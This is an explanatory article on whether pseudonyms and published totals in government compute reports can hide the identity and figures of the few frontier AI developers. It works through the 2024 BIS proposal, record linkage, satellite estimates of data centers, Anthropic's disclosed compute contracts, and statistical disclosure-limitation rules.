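# Re-identification of AI developers in compute reports when few firms train at frontier scale

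## Compute reports, pseudonyms and the few firms at the frontier

Compute reporting requires companies to tell a government about very large uses of computing power, or compute, to train or run AI models. Compute is measured in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. Governments have proposed such requirements, and adopted some of them, because compute is a rough but measurable sign of what a model may be able to do. The requirement can fall on the company that develops the model or on the compute provider, the cloud or data-center operator that supplies compute to customers. Because reports could reveal those customers' secrets, designers of reporting schemes borrow two protections from official statistics, replacing names with codes or publishing only totals.

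Both protections work best when a report could be about any of many firms, but only a handful of firms train the largest models, and much about their contracts, spending and sites is public. Some people conclude that no pseudonym can hide such a firm's identity. Others answer that a scheme can still protect the firm's figures, that the protection was always mainly for smaller customers, or that governments should name the largest developers anyway. Few people have written about this exact problem for compute, so much of the argument is borrowed from official statistics, a field that developed around censuses and surveys with many thousands of respondents.

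### An imagined report

Suppose a cloud company must tell a government agency about every customer above a certain size. It reports that customer K-07 is using 120,000 H100 equivalents at a data center in a named county for 90 days from 1 March.

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. Other AI chips are converted into a number of H100s, called H100 equivalents, so that customers with different hardware fit into one column. The compute threshold is the size that triggers the filing. K-07 is a pseudonym. Pseudonymization replaces a name in a record with a code that only some parties can reverse, in this case whoever holds the list matching codes to customers. Re-identification means working out whom the record describes without that list.

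A reader can use this record to estimate the size and end date of a training run. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so K-07's chips have a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, or 9.3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. If the customer gets a third of the peak speed out of its chips and uses all of it for one training run, the run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations and ends around the end of May. Any competitor would like to know the run's size and end date, and estimating them takes only the chip count, the dates and a guess about efficiency.

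How hard it is to put a name to K-07 depends on who is looking. The provider wrote the report and holds the contract, so the code conceals nothing from it. (It may still not know who is really behind the customer, since a subsidiary or a reseller can sign the contract. Know-your-customer duties, KYC for short, oblige a provider to establish who its customer is, and a US export rule of November 2026 turns on where a data center's customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.)

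Agency staff may not have the list of codes, but they have other reports. If one developer told them in January that it would start a very large training run in March, and K-07 takes over 120,000 chips in March, a clerk can match the developer to the code in minutes. Staff at other agencies have their own files, such as those on export licences, defense contracts or power supply. An agency's ability to identify developers therefore depends less on whether it holds the list of codes than on what other records it has.

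The public may also see the record, if it is leaked or published. Its members are on average the least informed readers, but they include the chip supplier, the landlord, the electric utility and every rival developer. A rival can rule out its own record, which leaves one fewer to choose from, and it probably also knows who bid against it for the same data center.

What these readers can learn comes in two kinds, which official statisticians keep apart.

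Identity disclosure means learning whose record it is. A reporter reads in a local newspaper that a certain developer has leased the only large data center in the county, and now knows who K-07 is. If the newspaper also printed the number of chips and the dates, she learns nothing else from this filing. But if the provider uses the same code every quarter, she can also identify the developer in every past and future filing under K-07.

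Attribute disclosure is learning a confidential value about a firm, whether or not the report hides the firm's name. Suppose the county's data center has two tenants, and the reporter knows which two, but the provider has coded them as K-07 and K-12. She cannot tell which code belongs to which firm, but both records show 120,000 chips, so she learns how many chips each firm has there. Attribute disclosure can also happen without codes. For example, an agency might name a customer openly and mean to keep the size of its training run secret, but publish the start date and chip count, which help readers estimate it.

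### What a crowd does

A record's anonymity set is the group of firms or people it could plausibly describe. In a coded health register, an entry for a 47-year-old nurse in a large city may fit hundreds of people. If a reader knows one such nurse, the chance that the entry is hers is then one in several hundred, if nothing else favors her over the rest. Pseudonymization for millions of people assumes that many people share each combination of facts left visible in the records, and that the reader has no outside list that would tell them apart.

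Even in a register of millions, the assumption fails for unusual people. A coded entry for a 104-year-old man in a small village has an anonymity set of one, and anyone in the village can tell whose it is. The size of the register doesn't protect him, because his anonymity depends on how many others look like him. A frontier developer, meaning a firm that trains models with about as much compute as the largest runs of its time, is in the same position. A provider may have a hundred thousand customers, but none of the others look like K-07.

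If each yes-or-no fact rules out half of the remaining candidates, it takes about 28 facts to single out one person among the roughly 340 million in the United States, but only four to single out one firm among 15. The imagined report already gives a site, a size, a start date and a duration. Real facts don't divide the candidates so evenly. The site alone may identify the firm, while the start date may rule out none.

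Aggregation, the other protection, means publishing totals or counts over several firms instead of each firm's record. It also depends on having many records. If one person in a city of a million earns $10,000 more, the city's average income rises by one cent, and nobody can work out her raise from the published average. With only four developers, a quarter of any change in one firm's figure shows up in the average, and each firm already knows one of the four figures. Differential privacy is a stricter version, in which the publisher adds random noise so that a published figure barely depends on any one record. The noise has to cover the largest difference that a single record could make. For the city's average that difference is tiny, so the figure stays useful. For a total over four developers, the noise would have to be about as large as one developer's entire figure.

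### The US proposal of September 2024

A government may have only a few firms in mind when it proposes compute reporting. The clearest example is a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defense industries. BIS announced it on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), as a duty for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". The full text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024).

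A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it was acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links of over 300 gigabits per second between its machines. The same would have applied to a company planning to do either within six months. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the cluster threshold comes to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running at a third of its peak would pass the training threshold in about five weeks. K-07 would exceed both thresholds.

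The first notice could be a short email. BIS would then send questions, with 30 days to answer, about the company's training plans, its physical and cyber security, who owns and holds the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought it important that the list was open-ended, since BIS could have asked about almost anything related to safety or national security. The presidential order behind the proposal also called for reports of the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. So a provider's report on its own cluster would have contained the site and size from the imagined report, and a reader who knew the tenant could have filled in the rest.

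In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies would be over the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The passage was meant to show that the rule would spare small businesses. People often give the expected number of respondents as 15, the top of that range. One source of that reading is a comment on the proposal from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year by 15 companies and complained that 333 hours each was far too low.

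Fifteen is therefore a ceiling. It covers models and clusters together, so a cloud company that owned an enormous cluster but trained nothing on it would count. The number of frontier developers among the 15 must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller, because BIS noted that the model threshold then exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology spread, but said that the Commerce Department would update the thresholds over time, which might limit the growth. A threshold that rises with the frontier deliberately keeps the reporting group small, which limits the regulator's workload but also keeps the anonymity set small.

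Under the proposal, companies would have reported to BIS under their own names, not pseudonyms. The duty fell on the companies themselves, unlike in a January 2024 Commerce proposal on the foreign customers of cloud providers. BIS already knew most of the names, having sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The companies' protection came from the Defense Production Act, the statute BIS relied on, which forbids publishing or disclosing information from these surveys unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

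Re-identification would have become a problem only when information from the reports left BIS. BIS has traditionally carried out its industry surveys at the request of other parts of government, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, and according to Bullock, these surveys usually end in a long written assessment of the industry. An assessment of the AI industry with the names removed would have drawn on at most 15 companies.

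The proposal never got that far. President Trump revoked the underlying order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025 (Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025). According to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, from the privacy association IAPP, that halted the pending rulemaking. The rule was still at the "Final Rule Stage" on the Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which Export Compliance Daily published that September in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weak evidence that the rule was still active, but it does mean that BIS had neither finished nor formally withdrawn it by then.

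### What a company has to hide

Comments on the proposal suggest that companies worry mostly about how securely BIS would hold their information and how it would use it, rather than about privacy in the ordinary sense. CCIA wrote of proprietary information "with potential security implications" and asked BIS to collect less data, provide a safer way than email to submit it, and state explicitly that nobody could obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request. Anthropic, as Bullock reports, wanted BIS to handle the sensitive answers securely, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could use the information for. Neither objected to mandatory reporting as such.

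These requests involve two interests, commercial confidentiality and security. A rival that knows the size and timing of a training run can guess when the next model is coming and how much its maker is spending. The security concern is that the answers to BIS's questions would have described how a company guards its model weights, and the cluster reports would have shown where the machines are. Both would be useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service.

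A person identified in a health register can lose her job, her marriage, or simply the ability to decide who knows about her illness, and her claim to privacy doesn't depend on the market value of the information. A company has no health or home life to protect, and the law gives it a much narrower claim to privacy. Its interest in secrecy is real, but it concerns particular facts, many of which lose their value with time. The size of a training run is very valuable to a competitor before the model goes on sale and much less so afterward. The location of a data center keeps its value longer because the data center doesn't move.

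## The argument that a pseudonym cannot hide a frontier developer

A data center's fixed location is also a good clue to who is using it, and the argument that pseudonyms fail for frontier developers rests on clues like this. A report about a very large customer has to contain something a government can use, such as a provider, a size or a date. Journalists, investors and researchers have already published much the same facts about the few firms large enough to appear in such reports, and anyone can compare them with the report.

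Statisticians call this kind of matching record linkage, and they developed it to link people's records across censuses, surveys and registers. It is easier with compute reports because there are far fewer candidates. But no US agency ever collected coded reports under the 2024 proposal, so the argument cannot draw on real filings. It depends on how the matching works and how much information is public.

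### Matching a record to a firm

A reader who wants to identify K-07 first lists every firm it could be. The compute threshold keeps this list short, since only customers above it appear in a report, and BIS expected at most 15 companies above its thresholds. She then collects what she can find about each firm's cloud contracts, chips, sites, total compute and plans. Finally, she goes through the report field by field and strikes out every firm that doesn't fit. If K-07 has 120,000 Nvidia chips that began work in March, she can rule out a developer that uses only Google's chips and a firm whose contract starts in September.

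Public facts can be wrong or out of date, so a careful reader would weigh the firms instead of striking them out. She can do this with Bayes' rule:

P(firm | record) = P(firm) × P(record | firm) ÷ (the sum of that product over all candidates)

P(firm) is the probability she gave the firm before she read the report. P(record | firm) is the probability of a record like this one if that firm were the customer. The division makes the candidates' probabilities add up to one. Ruling out a firm is the special case in which P(record | firm) is zero.

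Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If six firms are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A reader of a report with five fields needs only about half a bit from each to identify the developer. She may need less, because she rarely starts from equal odds. If she thinks one firm is 50% likely and the other five are 10% likely each, she starts with about 2.2 bits of uncertainty.

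### Six invented firms

Suppose six firms train at the frontier, and K-07's record contains a provider (the cloud company Meridian), a chip type, a county, a size and a start date. The names and figures in this table are invented.

| | Provider | Chips | Site | Size in H100 equivalents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-07's record | Meridian | Nvidia | Ashby County | 120,000 | 1 March |
| Alder | Owns its data centers | Its own design | Two sites, both elsewhere | 900,000 in total | Unknown |
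| Birch | Meridian | Nvidia | Ashby County | 400,000 in total | September |
| Cedar | Meridian | Meridian's own design | Another county | 500,000 in total | February |
| Dogwood | A rival cloud | Nvidia | Unknown | 70,000 in total | Unknown |
| Elm | Meridian | Nvidia | Unknown | 50,000 in total | January |
| Fir | Meridian | Nvidia | Ashby County | 300,000 in total | February |

A firm fits if its total compute is at least 120,000 H100 equivalents and its contract starts by 1 March. The reader also counts an unknown value as a fit, which favors the wrong firms.

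The provider column rules out Alder and Dogwood, and the chip column rules out Cedar. The site column rules out no one else, since Birch and Fir both rent in Ashby County and Elm might. Elm has too few chips and Birch's contract starts six months late, which leaves Fir.

Now suppose she allows for mistakes in the public facts, so that each mismatch divides a firm's weight by 20. Fir, with no mismatches, keeps a weight of 1. Birch and Elm have one mismatch each and get 1/20, Cedar and Dogwood have two and get 1/400, and Alder has three and gets 1/8,000. She divides each weight by the sum and gets probabilities of about 90% for Fir, 4.5% each for Birch and Elm, and almost nothing for the rest. Her uncertainty falls from 2.6 bits to about 0.6.

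This calculation slightly overstates how confident she can be, because it treats every field as separate evidence. A firm that doesn't rent from Meridian won't be in Meridian's data center either, so Alder's mismatches on provider and site partly repeat each other. But even if she counts only one mismatch against each of the other five firms, she still gets a probability of 80% for Fir.

Leaving the customer behind K-07 off the list would be a worse mistake. A government laboratory, trading firm or start-up that has announced nothing has no public facts that could contradict the record, so the reader could not use any field to rule it out. The reader has to judge how many such customers could pay for 120,000 chips. If the threshold rises with the frontier, fewer of them could afford to reach it.

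### Codes that repeat and firms that run out

An agency that wants to track a customer's growth has to link the customer's records from one quarter to the next, and the simplest way is to keep the code the same. The reader can then choose the quarter in which K-07 is easiest to identify. Suppose she has a one-in-five chance of identifying it in any given quarter (another invented figure), independently of the others. After eight quarters she has an 83% chance of having succeeded at least once, and one success identifies K-07 in all eight reports, including those from quarters when the press knew nothing.

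She can also combine weak evidence. If no single report shows whether K-07 is Birch or Fir, she can check which of them announced a big new contract in the quarter when K-07 doubled in size. Changing the codes every quarter offers limited protection, because the customer with 120,000 Nvidia chips in Ashby County in spring is very likely the customer with 120,000 there in summer.

Naming one firm also makes the others easier to name. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to match six codes to six firms, so identifying the whole set takes about 9.5 bits of information. Once the reader has identified Fir, 120 ways remain. (A rival developer starts at 120, since it recognizes its own record.) After she has identified three firms, six ways remain, and after five she can name the last by elimination, even if that firm has kept all its contracts secret.

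If each code covers a firm's entire compute, size alone may be enough to match all of them. The reader sorts the codes by size and the firms by estimated size, then pairs them off in order. If every firm is at least twice as large as the next one down, she will still get the order right when her estimates are off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. She doesn't have to make the estimates herself, because *Leading AI companies*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives figures for the compute that leading developers use. If two firms are within 10 or 20% of each other, she can't tell them apart by size, but she can still narrow each code to those two firms.

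### Supplier contracts in Anthropic's filing

This argument depends on how much is public, and a great deal is public about at least one frontier developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a stock-market listing, on 26 October 2026. In it Anthropic named its main suppliers of compute. The table gives the terms that the technology site Tom's Hardware collected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and Trainium is Amazon's.

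| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some capacity online in 2026 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX's AI business | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, full capacity expected December 2026 |
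| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

The amounts mix minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, so they don't add up to a meaningful total. Anthropic also gave no chip counts or power figures. Those omissions do more to hide the size of a training run than to hide a developer's name, because a reader can narrow down the name considerably from the supplier, chip type and start date. If Lambda, a cloud company much smaller than Amazon or Google, had to report a customer identified only by a code that was taking several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips a year, anyone who had seen this table would try Anthropic first. They would then only need to check whether Lambda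 has another customer of that size.

Anthropic has kept updating its figures. On 2 November it raised the Google commitment to about $121.3 billion and put its total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and priced its shares the next day. US-listed companies must publish accounts every quarter, as often as BIS wanted its reports.

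A good deal was public even before October, partly because either party to a contract may disclose it. On 6 May, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026)). Two weeks later, SpaceX filed for its own listing and named Anthropic as an example of a customer for spare capacity (quoted in Willison (2026)). SpaceX also disclosed the sites (Colossus and Colossus II), the fee of $1.25 billion a month and the end date of May 2029. If SpaceX had filed a coded report on a customer that arrived in Memphis that May, anyone who had read either document could have identified the customer as Anthropic.

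In June, while Anthropic's filing was still confidential, the trading platform Augment reconstructed several of its compute deals from public records in a newsletter, *Anthropic's S-1*. By 29 September, Reuters had seen a draft of the filing and published names and amounts for six partners, in a story CNA also ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. An outsider could have followed the SpaceX deal from nearly $45 billion in May to a possible $84.5 billion in that draft and $120.5 billion in October.

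The argument is strongest for Anthropic. Other developers have disclosed less, and OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. Some clues also get weaker with time. In October 2025, a large order of AMD chips pointed to OpenAI rather than Anthropic, because OpenAI had recently signed a deal with AMD while Anthropic was relying on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia (Observer, *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances*, 2025). A year later, AMD also supplies Anthropic, so AMD chips no longer distinguish the two.

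### Data centers in satellite images

Contracts rarely include a street address, but data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI keeps a database of the largest ones, which it finds through news stories, company announcements, satellite images and local permits. Its *Methodology* describes a search that started with little more information than K-07's record would give. The researchers had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

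They can also estimate the size of a site from images taken from above. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the fans on the cooling equipment indicate how much power the computers can draw. Dividing that power by the power each chip uses, including its share of the server and network, gives an estimate of the number of chips. If the researchers don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from the owner and what it was buying at the time. Images from successive months show when construction finished. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The chip counts must be somewhat less certain, since they also depend on a guess about the hardware.

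The database covers 96 sites, and some of their names include the user. Epoch AI's *data centers* lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana as the largest by power, with 1,037 megawatts and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. OpenAI Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns, has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. Mint reports that Amazon has dedicated its Rainier campus to Anthropic's models, so a coded record that named that site would also identify the customer. Anyone can download the data as a spreadsheet (Epoch AI's *Overview*), and companies can buy a satellite-based model from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

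Leaving the site out of the report may not hide the customer. Suppose a coded customer has a million H100 equivalents in one place. Allowing for an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a reader is left with a short list of four of the five largest sites in the database: SpaceX's Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. If the owner is also the user, as when SpaceX trains its own models, the code is pointless because the report already names the customer as the owner.

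Epoch AI estimates, though, that the database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. The missing sites are more likely to be small, since journalists and neighbors notice the big ones, but a customer the size of K-07 could be using one of them. The researchers also say that even when the rest of their analysis is correct, they sometimes don't know who uses a site or how much of it, because developers and cloud companies often keep that secret.

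### Several providers and intermediaries

A developer can make the record harder to interpret by spreading its work across chips and providers. Anthropic has software that distributes its workloads over four families of chips at several cloud companies (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It is also setting up Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the capacity. K-07 might therefore represent only an eighth of a developer's compute.

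A compute report might also name a company that nobody has heard of. In a $63 billion deal that its backers announced on 26 October, Blackstone and three banks will finance a newly created company to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*). A data-center operator required to report whose chips it houses could end up naming that company instead of Anthropic.

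This makes ranking by size unreliable. The largest developer may appear as eight mid-sized codes, while a smaller one that keeps everything with a single provider ranks first. It also makes it harder to identify firms by elimination, because the reader can no longer assume that each firm has only one code.

It does much less to hide the individual pieces. Each has its own provider, chip type and start date, so a developer with eight suppliers gives the reader eight records to try to identify, and most of them are still very large. The trade press reported even a 133-megawatt deal in Norway, which is small by Anthropic's standards (Forkast).

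Developers can often be identified through their intermediaries too, because the intermediaries rely on the developers' credit to borrow. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies carry the buildings and chips on their balance sheets, and they can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out. A landlord that borrows on the strength of its tenant usually has to tell its lenders who the tenant is and, if it is a listed company, may have to tell its shareholders too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced one Anthropic lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky to a filing by the landlord, TeraWulf, and found the debt of a chip-leasing company in the filings of four other companies.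 Filings don't reveal every deal, though. CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced one with Anthropic in a press release but mentioned it in none of its securities filings.

Regulators have their own reason to combine a developer's records from different providers. Governments set thresholds to catch very large users, and a developer that splits its compute across eight providers could stay below the threshold at each one. To add up the eight records, somebody has to trace subsidiaries and leasing companies to their parent and put everything under one code. The combined record shows the developer's full size, so ranking by size can again identify the developer.

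Splitting the records gives a developer some protection if the agency keeps the combined records to itself and lets outsiders see only the pieces. The protection is greatest where several large customers share a site, as Anthropic and SpaceX's own model developers do at Colossus II.

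## The argument that totals over a few firms give away their parts

If an agency replaced coded individual records with a single total for all reporting firms, each firm could subtract its own figure from that total. With only a few firms, the remainder would do little to hide the others' figures. The total would still give readers no provider, site or start date to match against the news.

When a published total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. If an agency announces that two developers together have 1.6 million H100 equivalents, the one with 900,000 knows that the other has 700,000, however carefully the other guarded its contracts. With three firms, each learns the sum of the other two, and any two that share their figures learn the third's. An outsider who gets a firm's figure from a leak or a company filing can also subtract it from the total.

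The compute figures in the examples that follow are invented, and the rules come from official statistics.

### The rules that statistical agencies use

Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they publish total sales or payrolls for an industry with a few big companies. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) is a long-standing US handbook on the problem, and the committee has since revised it as an online toolkit. Two of the handbook's rules are based on how closely the best-placed reader could estimate one firm's figure from a total.

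The firm best placed to estimate another firm's figure from the total is the second-largest, and its target is the largest. When it subtracts its own figure from the total, the remainder is smaller than any other rival of the largest firm could get. An error of a given size is also a smaller share of the largest firm's figure than of any other firm's. If the largest firm is safe from the second-largest, then every firm is safe from any other firm acting alone.

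Call the total T, the largest figure x₁ and the second-largest x₂. The second firm subtracts its own figure and gets T − x₂, which is the largest firm's figure plus the remainder, the sum of all the smaller firms. To find x₁ it has to guess the remainder. The first rule, the p-percent rule, assumes that it knows very little, only that the remainder lies between zero and twice its true value. Its guess can therefore be wrong by as much as the whole remainder, and its estimate of x₁ will be wrong by the same amount. The agency chooses a percentage p and calls the total unsafe if

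T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Suppose five firms have 900,000, 700,000, 500,000, 200,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, for a total of 2.4 million. Subtracting the two largest leaves 800,000. With p = 10, the remainder has to be at least 90,000, so the total passes easily.

A total over one or two firms always fails, because nothing is left after subtracting the two largest figures. A total over five can also fail. If the figures were 900, 60, 30, 20 and 10, the remainder would be 60. The second firm could subtract its own figure from the total and, knowing only that the other three add up to at most 120, place the largest between 840 and 960.

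The second rule, the pq rule, drops the assumption that competitors know so little. Here q is how precisely outsiders can estimate each firm's figure before the agency publishes anything, again as a percentage. The second firm's guess at the remainder is then wrong by at most q% of it, and the total is unsafe if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ q) × x₁

When q is 100, this is the p-percent rule again.

Now let outsiders know the three smallest firms to within 10%. The second firm subtracts its own 700 from 2,400 and gets 1,700. It knows that the remainder lies between 720 and 880, so the largest firm must have between 820 and 980. That is within 9% of the true figure, and an agency that wanted a margin of 10% can't publish the total. The formula agrees, since 800 is less than 900. (Strictly, the handbook requires p to be smaller than q, and here they are equal. But the total also fails with q = 11, because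 11% of 800 is 88, still under 90.)

Firms can also pool what they know. If the second and third firms compare figures, only 300 remains unknown to them, and they can place the largest firm's figure between 870 and 930. The handbook has a version of each rule for such coalitions. But O'Malley and Ernst (2007) warn in *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions* that an agency will withhold far too much if it assumes any business might collude with any other. They prefer to pool only establishments that belong to the same company.

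Assuming that firms learn each other's figures only by colluding may be too generous for compute. A cloud company that rents to three of the five developers already knows what each of them rents from it. Many business surveys contact only a sample of firms and weight their answers, so a company can't be sure which rivals are in the total or how much they count. Compute reports also lack this protection, because they cover every firm above the threshold.

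### How much outsiders already know

Whether the total of 2,400 is safe depends on q, which is uncertain for AI developers. If rivals know each other's total compute about as well as Epoch AI knows a data center's power, usually to within a factor of 1.4, q is roughly 40. The second firm can then only narrow the largest firm's compute to between 580 and 1,220, so the total passes with p = 10.

Used this way, the rule can lead an agency to withhold a total that reveals little new. If outsiders know every firm's compute to within 10%, the second-largest firm can already place the largest between 810 and 990 before the agency publishes anything. Publishing the total narrows that range to between 820 and 980, which is of little use to a competitor. The total fails the test mainly because so much was already public.

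Publishing a total does more harm when outsiders know some firms much better than others. Suppose the four smaller firms are listed on the stock market, and a reader can estimate their compute from their accounts to within 5%. The largest firm is private, and she knows only roughly how large it is. The four add up to 1,500, give or take 75, so once the agency publishes a total of 2,400 for all five, she can place the private firm between 825 and 975, without needing a figure of her own to subtract. Each firm that goes public therefore makes a published total more revealing about those that remain private. The danger is smaller in practice, since even Anthropic's prospectus, which described contracts in detail, left out the number of chips.

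### Two totals and one new cluster

A total that is safe to publish on its own may reveal information about one firm when compared with the previous quarter's total. Suppose the five firms report again three months later, after a newspaper has written that Firm A switched on a large new cluster, without saying how large. The change in the total may then indicate the cluster's size.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
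|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 900 | 1,300 | 400 |
| Firm B | 700 | 730 | 30 |
| Firm C | 500 | 510 | 10 |
| Firm D | 200 | 205 | 5 |
| Firm E | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,850 | 450 |

The agency publishes only the two totals, but any reader can subtract one from the other, which statisticians call differencing. A reader who assumes that the other four firms grew by between 0 and 5% can conclude that they added at most 75,000 H100 equivalents between them, and that Firm A's cluster has between 375,000 and 450,000. Firm B knows its own growth, so with the same assumption about the other three it can narrow the range to between 380,000 and 420,000.

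Both totals pass the p-percent rule with p = 10. In the second quarter the remainder is 820, and the rule requires only 130. But the change between the two totals fails when treated as a total itself. Its largest part is 400 and its second-largest is 30, which leaves a remainder of 20, and the rule requires 40 (10% of 400). O'Malley and Ernst mean their test to cover any value an agency publishes "directly or implicitly", which includes the difference between two published totals. An agency that reports every quarter would have to check each new total against all the earlier ones.

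Differencing works less well when all the firms are expanding at once. If the other four may have grown by up to 20% in the quarter, they could account for 300 of the 450, and Firm A's cluster could be as small as 150. This is probably closer to the real situation for developers with as many overlapping contracts as Anthropic. But growth is uneven, so a reader can wait for a quarter in which only one firm has something to announce.

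### What it costs to withhold figures or add noise

The usual response to an unsafe total is to leave it out, which statisticians call suppression. Suppressing only that total is seldom enough. If an agency publishes a national total and every state's total except one, a reader can work out the missing total by subtraction, so the agency has to suppress some safe totals as well.

The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers more than 10 million business locations. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bureau suppresses about 60% of the census's roughly 3.6 million statistics. Even this much suppression protects only against an attacker who can add and subtract the published figures but has no outside information. Readers of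 compute statistics would have a great deal of outside information.

States can also publish their own statistics from the same data, and Webb and colleagues warn that a reader who combines one state's release with the Bureau's could undo the protection of another state's data. Compute reporting could have the same weakness if several governments collected reports from the same developers. If one government published the total worldwide compute of six firms and another published the total for five of them, anyone could subtract to find the sixth firm's exact figure.

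Agencies also have to keep p secret. In the handbook's example, an agency protects each withheld figure by 20% in either direction, and a reader works out from the rest of the table that one withheld figure lies between 80 and 120. If she knows about the 20%, she knows that the figure is 100. A compute agency could therefore tell developers which rule it used, but not how much protection the rule gave them.

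Suppression would also leave a compute agency with little to publish. The Bureau can drop 60% of its figures and still have more than a million, but an agency whose only figure is a total over five firms would have none left. It could make the total of 2,400 publishable by adding many small customers who together have another 100, provided outsiders cannot estimate that 100 more closely than to within 10%. That would raise the remainder to 900, just enough to pass. But the total would no longer cover only frontier developers, and the threshold exists to spare small customers from reporting.

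Adding noise to totals avoids leaving blanks, but it makes them less accurate when one firm is large. Differential privacy has a setting called epsilon, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. With epsilon = 1, adding or removing a firm changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of about 2.7. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest contribution one firm could make, divided by epsilon. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.41 times that scale.

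To hide whether the largest of the five firms is in the total, the noise scale has to be 900, which gives a standard deviation of about 1,273, or 53% of the true total. The published total would be below zero about one time in 29. If the same 2,400 came from thousands of small customers, none with more than 1, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, and nobody using the total would notice the noise.

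The five-firm figure is a little optimistic. The agency can't base the noise on the largest firm's true size without hinting at that size, so it needs a cap that doesn't depend on the data. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) describes how a high cap adds too much noise, while a low cap reduces the big firms' values so much that the total is wrong. With a cap of 200, the noise on the five-firm total has a standard deviation of about 283, but the four largest firms count as 200 each, so the sum is 900 instead of 2,400.

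Each release weakens the protection. Four quarterly totals, each published at epsilon = 1, have a combined epsilon of 4. To keep the combined epsilon at 1 for the year, the agency would have to make the noise on each total four times as large, with a standard deviation of about 5,100, more than twice the total.

Standard noise may be unsuitable here. Webb and colleagues say that hiding the presence of an employer like the Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 workers, would make the regional statistics meaningless, and that its presence isn't a secret anyway. Researchers have proposed scaling the protection to a firm's size or hiding its exact value only within a range, and both preserve more accuracy.

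### The Federal Reserve's district totals

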